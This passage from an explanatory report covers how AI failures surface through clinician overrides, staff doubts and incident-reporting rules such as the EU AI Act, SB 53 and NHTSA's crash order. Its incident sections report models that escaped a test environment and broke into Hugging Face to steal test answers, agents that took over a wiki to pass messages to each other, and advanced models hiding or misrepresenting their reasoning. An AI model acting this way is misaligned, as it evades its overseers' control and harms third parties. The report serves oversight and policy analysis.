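- **Ratings:** Clinicians rated about one in eight of the tool's responses. About 13% of the ratings were negative in the first two weeks, while Penda was still revising the tool's instructions, and 4% to 7% in later weeks.
- **Survey:** All 36 clinicians with the tool who answered an anonymous survey said it improved care, but 21 others did not answer. The clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved got worse towards the end of the study, so the survey may have missed the people with the most doubts.
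- **Time:** The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. The difference was largest when the tool had responded many times, which suggests that clinicians spent the extra time acting on its advice, not doubting it.

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, mainly tested whether the tool helped patients recover. The randomised trial ran from April to July 2025 with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not establish that the tool helped patients recover, though the tool did improve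 clinicians' notes and treatment plans.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial. They judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%.

The experts considered 72% of the clinicians' 1,000 decisions unjustified. That figure includes decisions to follow the advice, so it is not the share of dismissals that were wrong. But clinicians rejected or only partly followed far more advice than the experts found fault with, so a manager who treated every ignored warning as evidence of a fault would have badly misjudged the tool.

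However, the experts had only the records, while the clinicians had seen the patients. One clinician in the earlier study complained that red warnings about prescribing injections still appeared after the clinician had recorded that a patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. That complaint reveals a specific fault that a count of ignored warnings cannot.

Ignoring a correct warning can be dangerous. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home a child who may need surgery. During the 2025 study, an infant died after the tool recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda could not tell whether the clinician had seen the warnings, because the software did not yet record acknowledgements. Override logs should therefore record whether the warning appeared on the screen.

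### Complaints about the Post Office's Horizon system

The best-known British case of ignored distrust involved Horizon, an ordinary accounting system that did not use AI. Fujitsu supplied it, and the Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran many of the branches, soon complained that it showed shortfalls they could not explain.

The Post Office insisted that the system was reliable and blamed the missing money on theft or carelessness. Helpline staff told some callers that nobody else had the problem. Many sub-postmasters paid the supposed shortfalls from their own savings. Courts convicted more than 900 people, mostly in prosecutions the Post Office brought itself.

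In December 2019, in a case with 555 claimants, the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon had created false shortfalls. Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions in 2024.

A single complaint was weak evidence, because some branches do lose money through theft or mistakes. Similar complaints from hundreds of people who did not know each other were much stronger evidence, but someone had to collect and compare them. The sub-postmasters could not easily prove a fault themselves, because the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the detailed records. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

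An independent reviewer could have compared the rate of unexplained shortfalls before and after each branch received Horizon. A sudden rise at branches with long-serving, previously reliable managers would have been hard to attribute to dishonesty. An organization that deploys an AI system could make the same comparison when staff blame the new tool for errors and management blames the staff.

### Doubts at Anthropic and OpenAI

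Staff at AI companies sometimes have doubts about a model before its release, as OpenAI's testers did in 2025. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios in November, Mills (2026) reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates.

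According to these sources, the models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and the most advanced ones have hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Axios they feared executives would put profit before safety.

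OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. Neither company disputed in its reply that employees had these doubts.

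The report is good evidence that some people close to the models are seriously worried, but it doesn't show how many. Two dozen people could be a small minority or a majority of the staff who work on safety, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a journalist. Their doubts also concern models that the public cannot yet use, so they are a warning of possible failures rather than evidence of failures in released products. Each company could learn more by regularly surveying its staff anonymously about whether a particular model is safe to release and what evidence would change their minds.

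### A procedure for reviewing overrides

A deployer can turn overrides into useful evidence in three steps.

**1. Recording a reason for each override.** A menu could offer "wrong or missing data", "the case has changed", "advice not possible here", "I disagree with the advice" and "other". The software should automatically save the output, the data behind it and whether the user saw the output. At ten seconds each, recording reasons for 168 overrides a week would take staff 28 minutes in total. Staff in a hurry may choose "other" every time, so the menu must be short, and managers should not use the answers to rank people.

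**2. Expert review of a random sample** can show whether a rise in overrides reflects more errors or only more distrust. In the earlier example, the override rate rose from 16.8% to 20.3% because the error rate tripled. It would have risen by the same amount if the error rate had stayed at 5% and staff had overridden 18.7% of correct outputs instead of 15%.

| | Normal week | More errors | More distrust |
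|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Override rate | 16.8% | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| Overrides in which the system was wrong | 15% | 37% | 12% |
| Expected number in a sample of 50 overrides | 7 | 19 | 6 |
| Accepted outputs that were wrong | 3% | 9% | 3% |

Expert review of overrides can reveal a decline in the system's accuracy even if the override rate hardly changes. When staff override only 20% of wrong outputs, a rise in errors from 5% to 15% adds half a percentage point to the override rate, but the share of overrides in which the system was wrong rises from 7% to 19%. To detect that change, experts would need to review roughly 35 overrides, not many fewer than the 43 or so outputs they would need to check in a random audit. If staff override half of wrong outputs, about 20 reviews are enough. Experts should also check some accepted outputs, because automation bias can lead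 staff to accept serious errors.

Reviewers should not know what the staff member decided, and ideally they should see more than the notes. In a study at two Nigerian clinics, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless et al., 2026), on-site physicians examined and treated patients and compared care plans written for those patients with and without AI, not knowing which plans had used it. Most deployers could afford to do this for only a few cases.

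Reviewers also disagree. When two physicians in the 2025 Penda study rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only slightly to moderately better than chance. Penda's audit of 100 cases from the button-operated version found no harmful advice, but the later review of that version found harmful advice in 7.8% of records. At that rate, a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain some, so the reviewers probably used different standards. A deployer should therefore have two experts judge some of the same cases and agree on written examples of what counts as an error.

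**3. Staff should learn the result.** If the system was wrong, the person who overrode it should learn what the deployer or developer will do about the error, and colleagues should get a warning. If the system was right, an explanation could reduce unwarranted distrust. Staff who never hear back have little reason to keep giving honest answers. In the South Australian hospital survey, lack of feedback was the most common barrier to reporting. A monthly summary could list the number of overrides reviewed, the faults found and the repairs outstanding.

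## Incident reporting rules and confidential channels

A hospital that reviews its staff's overrides of an AI tool may find a fault, but other hospitals using the tool won't learn of it unless somebody reports it outside the organisation. The law now requires developers to report some AI failures, and confidential channels let individuals voluntarily report other failures.

### Choices in designing a reporting system

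A reporting system can help people learn from failures or hold somebody responsible for them. These aims can conflict, because a company that expects a fine has a reason not to volunteer a report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine American industries and finds that few systems serve both.

Incident reporting can be mandatory or voluntary, and the United States has examples of both. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes voluntary, confidential reports of safety problems from pilots and other aviation workers.

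| Choice | NHTSA's crash order | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | Manufacturers and operators, by law | Individuals, voluntarily |
| What triggers a report? | A crash that meets set criteria | Anything the person thinks unsafe |
| What is the deadline? | Five days for serious crashes | None, but immunity requires a report within ten days |
| Who sees it? | The regulator, and the public in edited form | The space agency NASA, which removes names before sharing it |
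| Is the reporter protected? | No | Yes, within limits |
| Who analyses it? | The regulator's investigators | NASA's aviation experts, who also publish lessons |

Inviting several groups to report can reveal more failures. A European Commission poll found that 81% of consumers who had reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. An AI developer or regulator that waits for users to get in touch could miss most complaints, because users will take them to the company whose app or website they used.

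Companies can avoid reporting when the rules are vague about what must be reported. When NHTSA's rules on safety defects were unclear, some car manufacturers denied that defects existed, and one later recalled cars for the problem it had denied. A narrow exemption can have the same effect. Some American states did not require companies to report a theft of encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

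A short deadline lets an authority act while a danger continues, but the company may not yet know the cause. Many rules therefore allow a brief first report and a fuller one later.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as tools that score borrowers or job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Sidhu and colleagues list deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases.

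An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not name Article 73 among the postponed provisions, so Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk. Until they apply, developers seem to have nothing to report under Article 73, which fits the Slovenian regulator's view that reporting starts in December 2027 at the earliest.

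Some industries will have narrower duties because they already report failures under other laws. Banks will have to report only incidents that involve fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The same limit will apply to medical device manufacturers, which report injuries under device law.

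Article 73 does not cover near misses, and it covers a slow decline in performance only after serious harm. The Act also requires a deployer to stop using a high-risk system, and to tell the developer and the authority, if it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. A developer that withdraws a dangerous system must also inform the authorities. From December 2027, these two duties could reveal some near misses and abandoned systems. However, an employer that drops a hiring tool because it is useless, but not dangerous, will not have to tell anyone.

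### General-purpose models under the EU's AI Act

Under separate rules in Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets firmer deadlines, including five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's template explains that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, to make companies less afraid of reporting.

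Three incidents in 2026 tested these rules, all involving OpenAI.

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in a closed environment. The models used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI told the public and the EU AI Office about the incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers this incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

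**The German wiki.** In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, though its leaders had known for weeks. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the company later filed a report, but the Commission would not disclose when. Nobody has shown that the agents caused measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines clearly applied.

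OpenAI filed no formal report on the incident known as RubyGems, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The EU AI Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

It is also unclear how the Act applies to models that cause harm before their release. The Act exempts research and testing, but not tests in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts disagree about how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test, and some want to update the law. The exemption matters because developers often test their most capable models with fewer safeguards than they use in public releases.

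*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission evidently did not think it could answer these questions from the reports it already had.

The public cannot check the reports either. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports on high-risk systems and on general-purpose models go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them.

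### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with an extremely large amount of computing power. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm (the law defines such risks as ones that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage)
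- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

The developer has 15 days to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

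New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, uses California's definition of a reportable incident but gives developers 72 hours to report. New York adopted that definition in 2026, replacing a trigger based on at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Illinois's SB 315 also uses California's definition.

Only the fourth category can include an event that has harmed nobody, and even the Hugging Face break-in may not qualify. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, write that the models may have used every available means to finish the task without trying to hide what they were doing. It would be even harder to show that the incident materially increased the risk of catastrophe. A developer might have to investigate for weeks to learn whether a model had deceived it, although reports are meant to produce that information.

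Arnold and Llerena also criticise how little a report must contain. The state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. Policymakers who wanted to learn from the Hugging Face incident would need to know how strong the closed environment was, what instructions the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice the attack, and whether anything similar had happened before.

SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents to the state, and it requires the largest developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries might reveal a problem before it causes harm. But Arnold and Llerena warn that companies required to share their assessments have a reason to do fewer or less thorough ones unless the law sets minimum standards.

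No official count of reports under California's SB 53 exists yet. The state keeps individual reports confidential and will publish anonymous summaries each year from 2027. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but outsiders have little chance of noticing when a company fails to file a report.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

NHTSA's order has produced much more public data than any of these laws. It covers crashes of fully automated cars and of cars that assist a driver, if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. In June 2025, an amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report a serious crash, such as one that kills somebody, sends somebody to hospital or sets off an airbag. Companies report less serious crashes of fully automated cars monthly if the damage exceeds $1,000.

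The 1,021 crashes that Mengesha and colleagues counted for 2025 were reported under this order. The order does not require companies to report how far their cars drove, so NHTSA cannot calculate a crash rate from these reports alone. A gradual decline in a car's software would therefore show up only if it caused more crashes and someone got the mileage from another source.

Some filings are late or incomplete. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months after they happened. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The public data still lists Tesla's crashes, but Tesla has had its written accounts of them removed as confidential business information. NHTSA has punished an incomplete report at least once, fining Cruise $1.5 million for omitting that its car had dragged a woman.

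The order does not cover near misses. In 2025, Austin's school district recorded Waymo's driverless cars illegally passing stopped school buses at least 19 times. No car hit a child, so Waymo did not have to report these events under the order. The district knew about them because its buses carry cameras. Waymo recalled its software that December.

The table compares the five sets of rules.

| Rules | Time to report | Slow degradation | Near miss | Quiet abandonment |
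|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | 2 to 15 days | Only after serious harm | No | No, though other duties cover some dangerous systems |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | "Without undue delay"; the code sets deadlines in days | Only after serious harm | Generally no | No |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Only after extreme harm, or if loss of control injures someone | Only some cases of deception | No |
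| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours | As in California | As in California | No |
| NHTSA's crash order | 5 days, or monthly for lesser crashes | Only if it leads to crashes | No | No |

None of these rules would have required a hospital to report that Epic's first sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases. They also would not cover a chatbot whose advice gradually got worse, unless someone could connect the decline to a serious harm.

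### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the other airline.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a programme for reporting such events. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to run the programme. NASA doesn't regulate airlines and can't punish pilots. The FAA also involved the industry early in the design.

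A report to ASRS goes through these steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker describes what happened. The form includes a name and phone number.
2. Aviation experts read the report and look for urgent hazards. They may call the person for more detail.
3. NASA removes names and other identifying details, and returns the part of the form with the person's name as proof that they reported.
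4. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can fix it.
5. NASA adds selected reports to a public database and discusses some in a monthly newsletter, so that pilots can learn from one another and see that somebody reads their reports.

If a pilot reports a violation within ten days and the FAA learns of it from another source, the FAA can still put the violation on record but will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This immunity applies only if the violation was unintentional, did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and was the pilot's first in five years. This arrangement encourages honest reports of mistakes without protecting reckless pilots.

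ASRS has received more than two million reports, and some of its information was available from no other source. The number of accidents it has prevented is harder to estimate, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. The airline survey also showed that pilots may leave nearly all events of some kinds unreported, so the number of reports can't measure how often a problem occurs.

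### Whether ASRS would work for AI

The Federal Railroad Administration tried to repeat the success of ASRS by setting up a similar confidential system for reporting close calls on the railways and having NASA run it, but the attempt largely failed. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. A trusted, independent operator is therefore not enough to make such a system succeed.

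AI developers might be even harder to recruit. They compete fiercely, and a useful report might reveal how they trained a model or what an unreleased one can do. Removing names would not always help. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a competitor could probably guess which model a detailed report described.

AI engineers are also in a different position from pilots. A pilot may die in an accident, whereas an engineer who notices a fault in a chatbot is rarely among its victims. Engineers have no licence that a regulator could suspend, so immunity like that offered by ASRS would be worth little to them. They are more likely to fear losing their jobs or shares. Pilots also have strong unions, which help run another FAA reporting programme, while AI workers have almost no unions.

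*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that close cooperation with industry could make an AI regulator too sympathetic to the companies it oversees.

The aviation analogy fits people who use AI better than its developers. Nurses in hundreds of hospitals may use the same prediction tool, much as pilots at many airlines fly the same aircraft. Nurses also hold professional licences and fear blame for mistakes, and they can describe what happened without revealing how the model works. An independent body could remove the names of the nurse and hospital from a report but keep the tool's name and version, which other hospitals need. A confidential reporting system for AI could therefore start with professions such as nursing and teaching.

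### Protection for AI whistleblowers

A confidential reporting system is of limited use if the employer is hiding the problem. A worker may then need to report it to a regulator, with legal protection against being dismissed for doing so.

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. It also bans contracts that prevent such reports, which limits agreements like those OpenAI once asked departing employees to sign. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

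These protections cover only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who learns that a chatbot gives worse medical advice than it did last year would probably not qualify, because the engineer may not do that work and the danger falls far short of a catastrophe. Other laws might protect the engineer, but usually only if the company has broken a rule.

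Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected employees, contractors and former staff who report violations of the AI Act. Authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and respond on its substance within three months. The AI Office opened an anonymous online channel in November 2025 and can use it to send questions back to the whistleblower. However, the directive protects reports about breaches of the law, so a worker may not be sure of protection when the Act does not clearly require anyone to report a failure.

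The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that US senators introduced in May 2025, would fill part of this gap. It would protect AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one has broken an existing law.

### Voluntary reporting in health care

A 2005 law lets American hospitals send confidential reports of errors to patient-safety organisations, which analyse cases from many hospitals. The law generally prevents people who sue a hospital from obtaining the material the hospital prepares for these organisations, though they can still obtain the patient's ordinary medical records. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports.

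In a 2023 executive order, President Biden told the health department to work with these organisations on a common way to identify clinical errors caused by AI, and to plan a central collection of cases. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Private bodies have since taken up the idea. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It recommends that hospitals voluntarily report AI safety events to patient-safety organisations or similar bodies, without identifying patients or the hospital. Hospitals do not have to follow the guidance to be accredited.

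In the United Kingdom, patients and clinicians can report problems with medical software, including AI, through the medicines regulator's Yellow Card scheme. Many people who notice a problem will probably not report it, as is the case with voluntary reporting of drug side effects.

Confidentiality has a drawback in health care as well. If a patient-safety organisation learns that a tool fails in a dozen hospitals but tells only its members, other hospitals could still buy the tool without knowing about the failures.

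### The dispute over near misses

Some researchers want developers and deployers to report every incident and near miss, however minor. Sidhu and colleagues cite one such proposal, by Dixon and Frase. Supporters argue that harms that look trivial one at a time can be severe in total, and that near misses reveal dangers before anyone is hurt. Near misses are also far more common than harmful events, up to 300 times as common by one estimate. In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

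The main objection, based on the same figures, is that authorities could not read so many reports. If an authority receives 200 reports of serious AI harm a year and near misses are 300 times as common, it would get another 60,000 reports. Reading them at half an hour each would take 30,000 hours, or the work of about 18 full-time employees. Some would be ordinary product complaints.

This is possible for a well-funded agency. ASRS receives around 100,000 reports a year, though its staff analyse only some of them in detail. It would be unrealistic for a small state office.

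Liability is a harder objection. Research on cybersecurity found that some firms deliberately document less after a breach because lawyers could use the records against them. A strict duty to report every near miss could similarly make an AI developer less willing to search its logs, so the authority would learn less than before. Companies might also comply by describing every event in the same cautious legal language, which would give readers no useful information.

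Some evidence suggests that mandatory reporting improves companies' behaviour. When American states required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general, complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies improved their security to avoid having to report. But the result may not hold for AI incidents, because a data breach is easier to define than a near miss by a chatbot.

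The dispute is partly about how much each report must contain. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law can cover many more events if it requires little information about each, with detailed reports only for the most serious. They also suggest periodic reports, which could combine similar events and leave out names. A developer might report a death within days, but send a quarterly table showing how often its models tried to get around restrictions, how many tasks they performed and how it searched for such attempts. The authority could then request full details of a random sample. Reading 500 of the 60,000 near misses would take 250 hours, compared with 30,000 hours for all of them.

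The number of tasks is essential because a developer that searches more carefully will find more near misses. An authority that punished high near-miss counts would discourage developers from looking. It would do better to penalise false or missing reports, and to give some legal protection to the analysis a company submits, but not to the underlying facts.

One event can also trigger several reporting duties. In American cybersecurity, for example, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. A single form that several authorities accept would reduce the work and make the reports easier to combine.

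### Registers of discontinued systems

None of the reporting rules compared here requires an organisation to explain publicly why it stopped using an AI system. Some public lists do record that a system has ended. The EU's database of high-risk systems will show whether each one is still on the market, no longer available or recalled. American federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, which can mark a use as retired, but "retired" could equally describe a tool that harmed people, lost its funding or was replaced by a better version.

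Drug regulation has a more informative precedent. When a manufacturer stops selling a drug in the United States, the FDA moves it to a public list of discontinued products. Before another company can sell a generic copy, the FDA must decide whether the manufacturer withdrew the original for reasons of safety or effectiveness, and it publishes its decision. Manufacturers of certain essential drugs must also tell the FDA in advance that they will stop production, and why.

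Governments could begin with their own AI systems. In *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane proposes that the British government extend its public records of algorithmic tools to include incidents in public services. The government could also add discontinued systems to these records at little extra cost.

A useful entry could be short, giving the product and version, the purpose, the dates of use, the main reasons for stopping and any evidence for them. For example, a hospital might write that it used a sepsis tool for 18 months and stopped because the tool caught only 41% of cases in a final check of 400 patients. The form should allow several reasons, since poor performance and a tight budget often go together.

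Organisations might be reluctant to say why they stopped using a system. A hospital might fear that the developer would sue, or might have signed a contract that restricts criticism, so it might give only "business reasons". A fixed list of reasons and legal protection for honest entries would help. Developers could fairly object that a tool may fail because a hospital installed it badly, so they should have the right to add a reply. Readers might also treat the register as a blacklist and blame the organisations that were careful enough to stop.

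The register's largest weakness is that an organisation that quietly drops a system may not report doing so. Like the list of approved projects suggested for Uganda, the register should therefore include systems from the start, and its operators should ask every year whether each is still in use. If nobody answers, they would change the entry to "status unknown", which would itself give buyers a reason to ask questions.

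Suppose 100 hospitals register the same tool, and three years later 55 still use it, 25 have stopped because it performed poorly, 12 have stopped for other reasons and 8 have not replied. A buyer would know that between 25% and 33% of the hospitals had dropped the tool for poor performance, depending on what happened at the 8 that did not reply.
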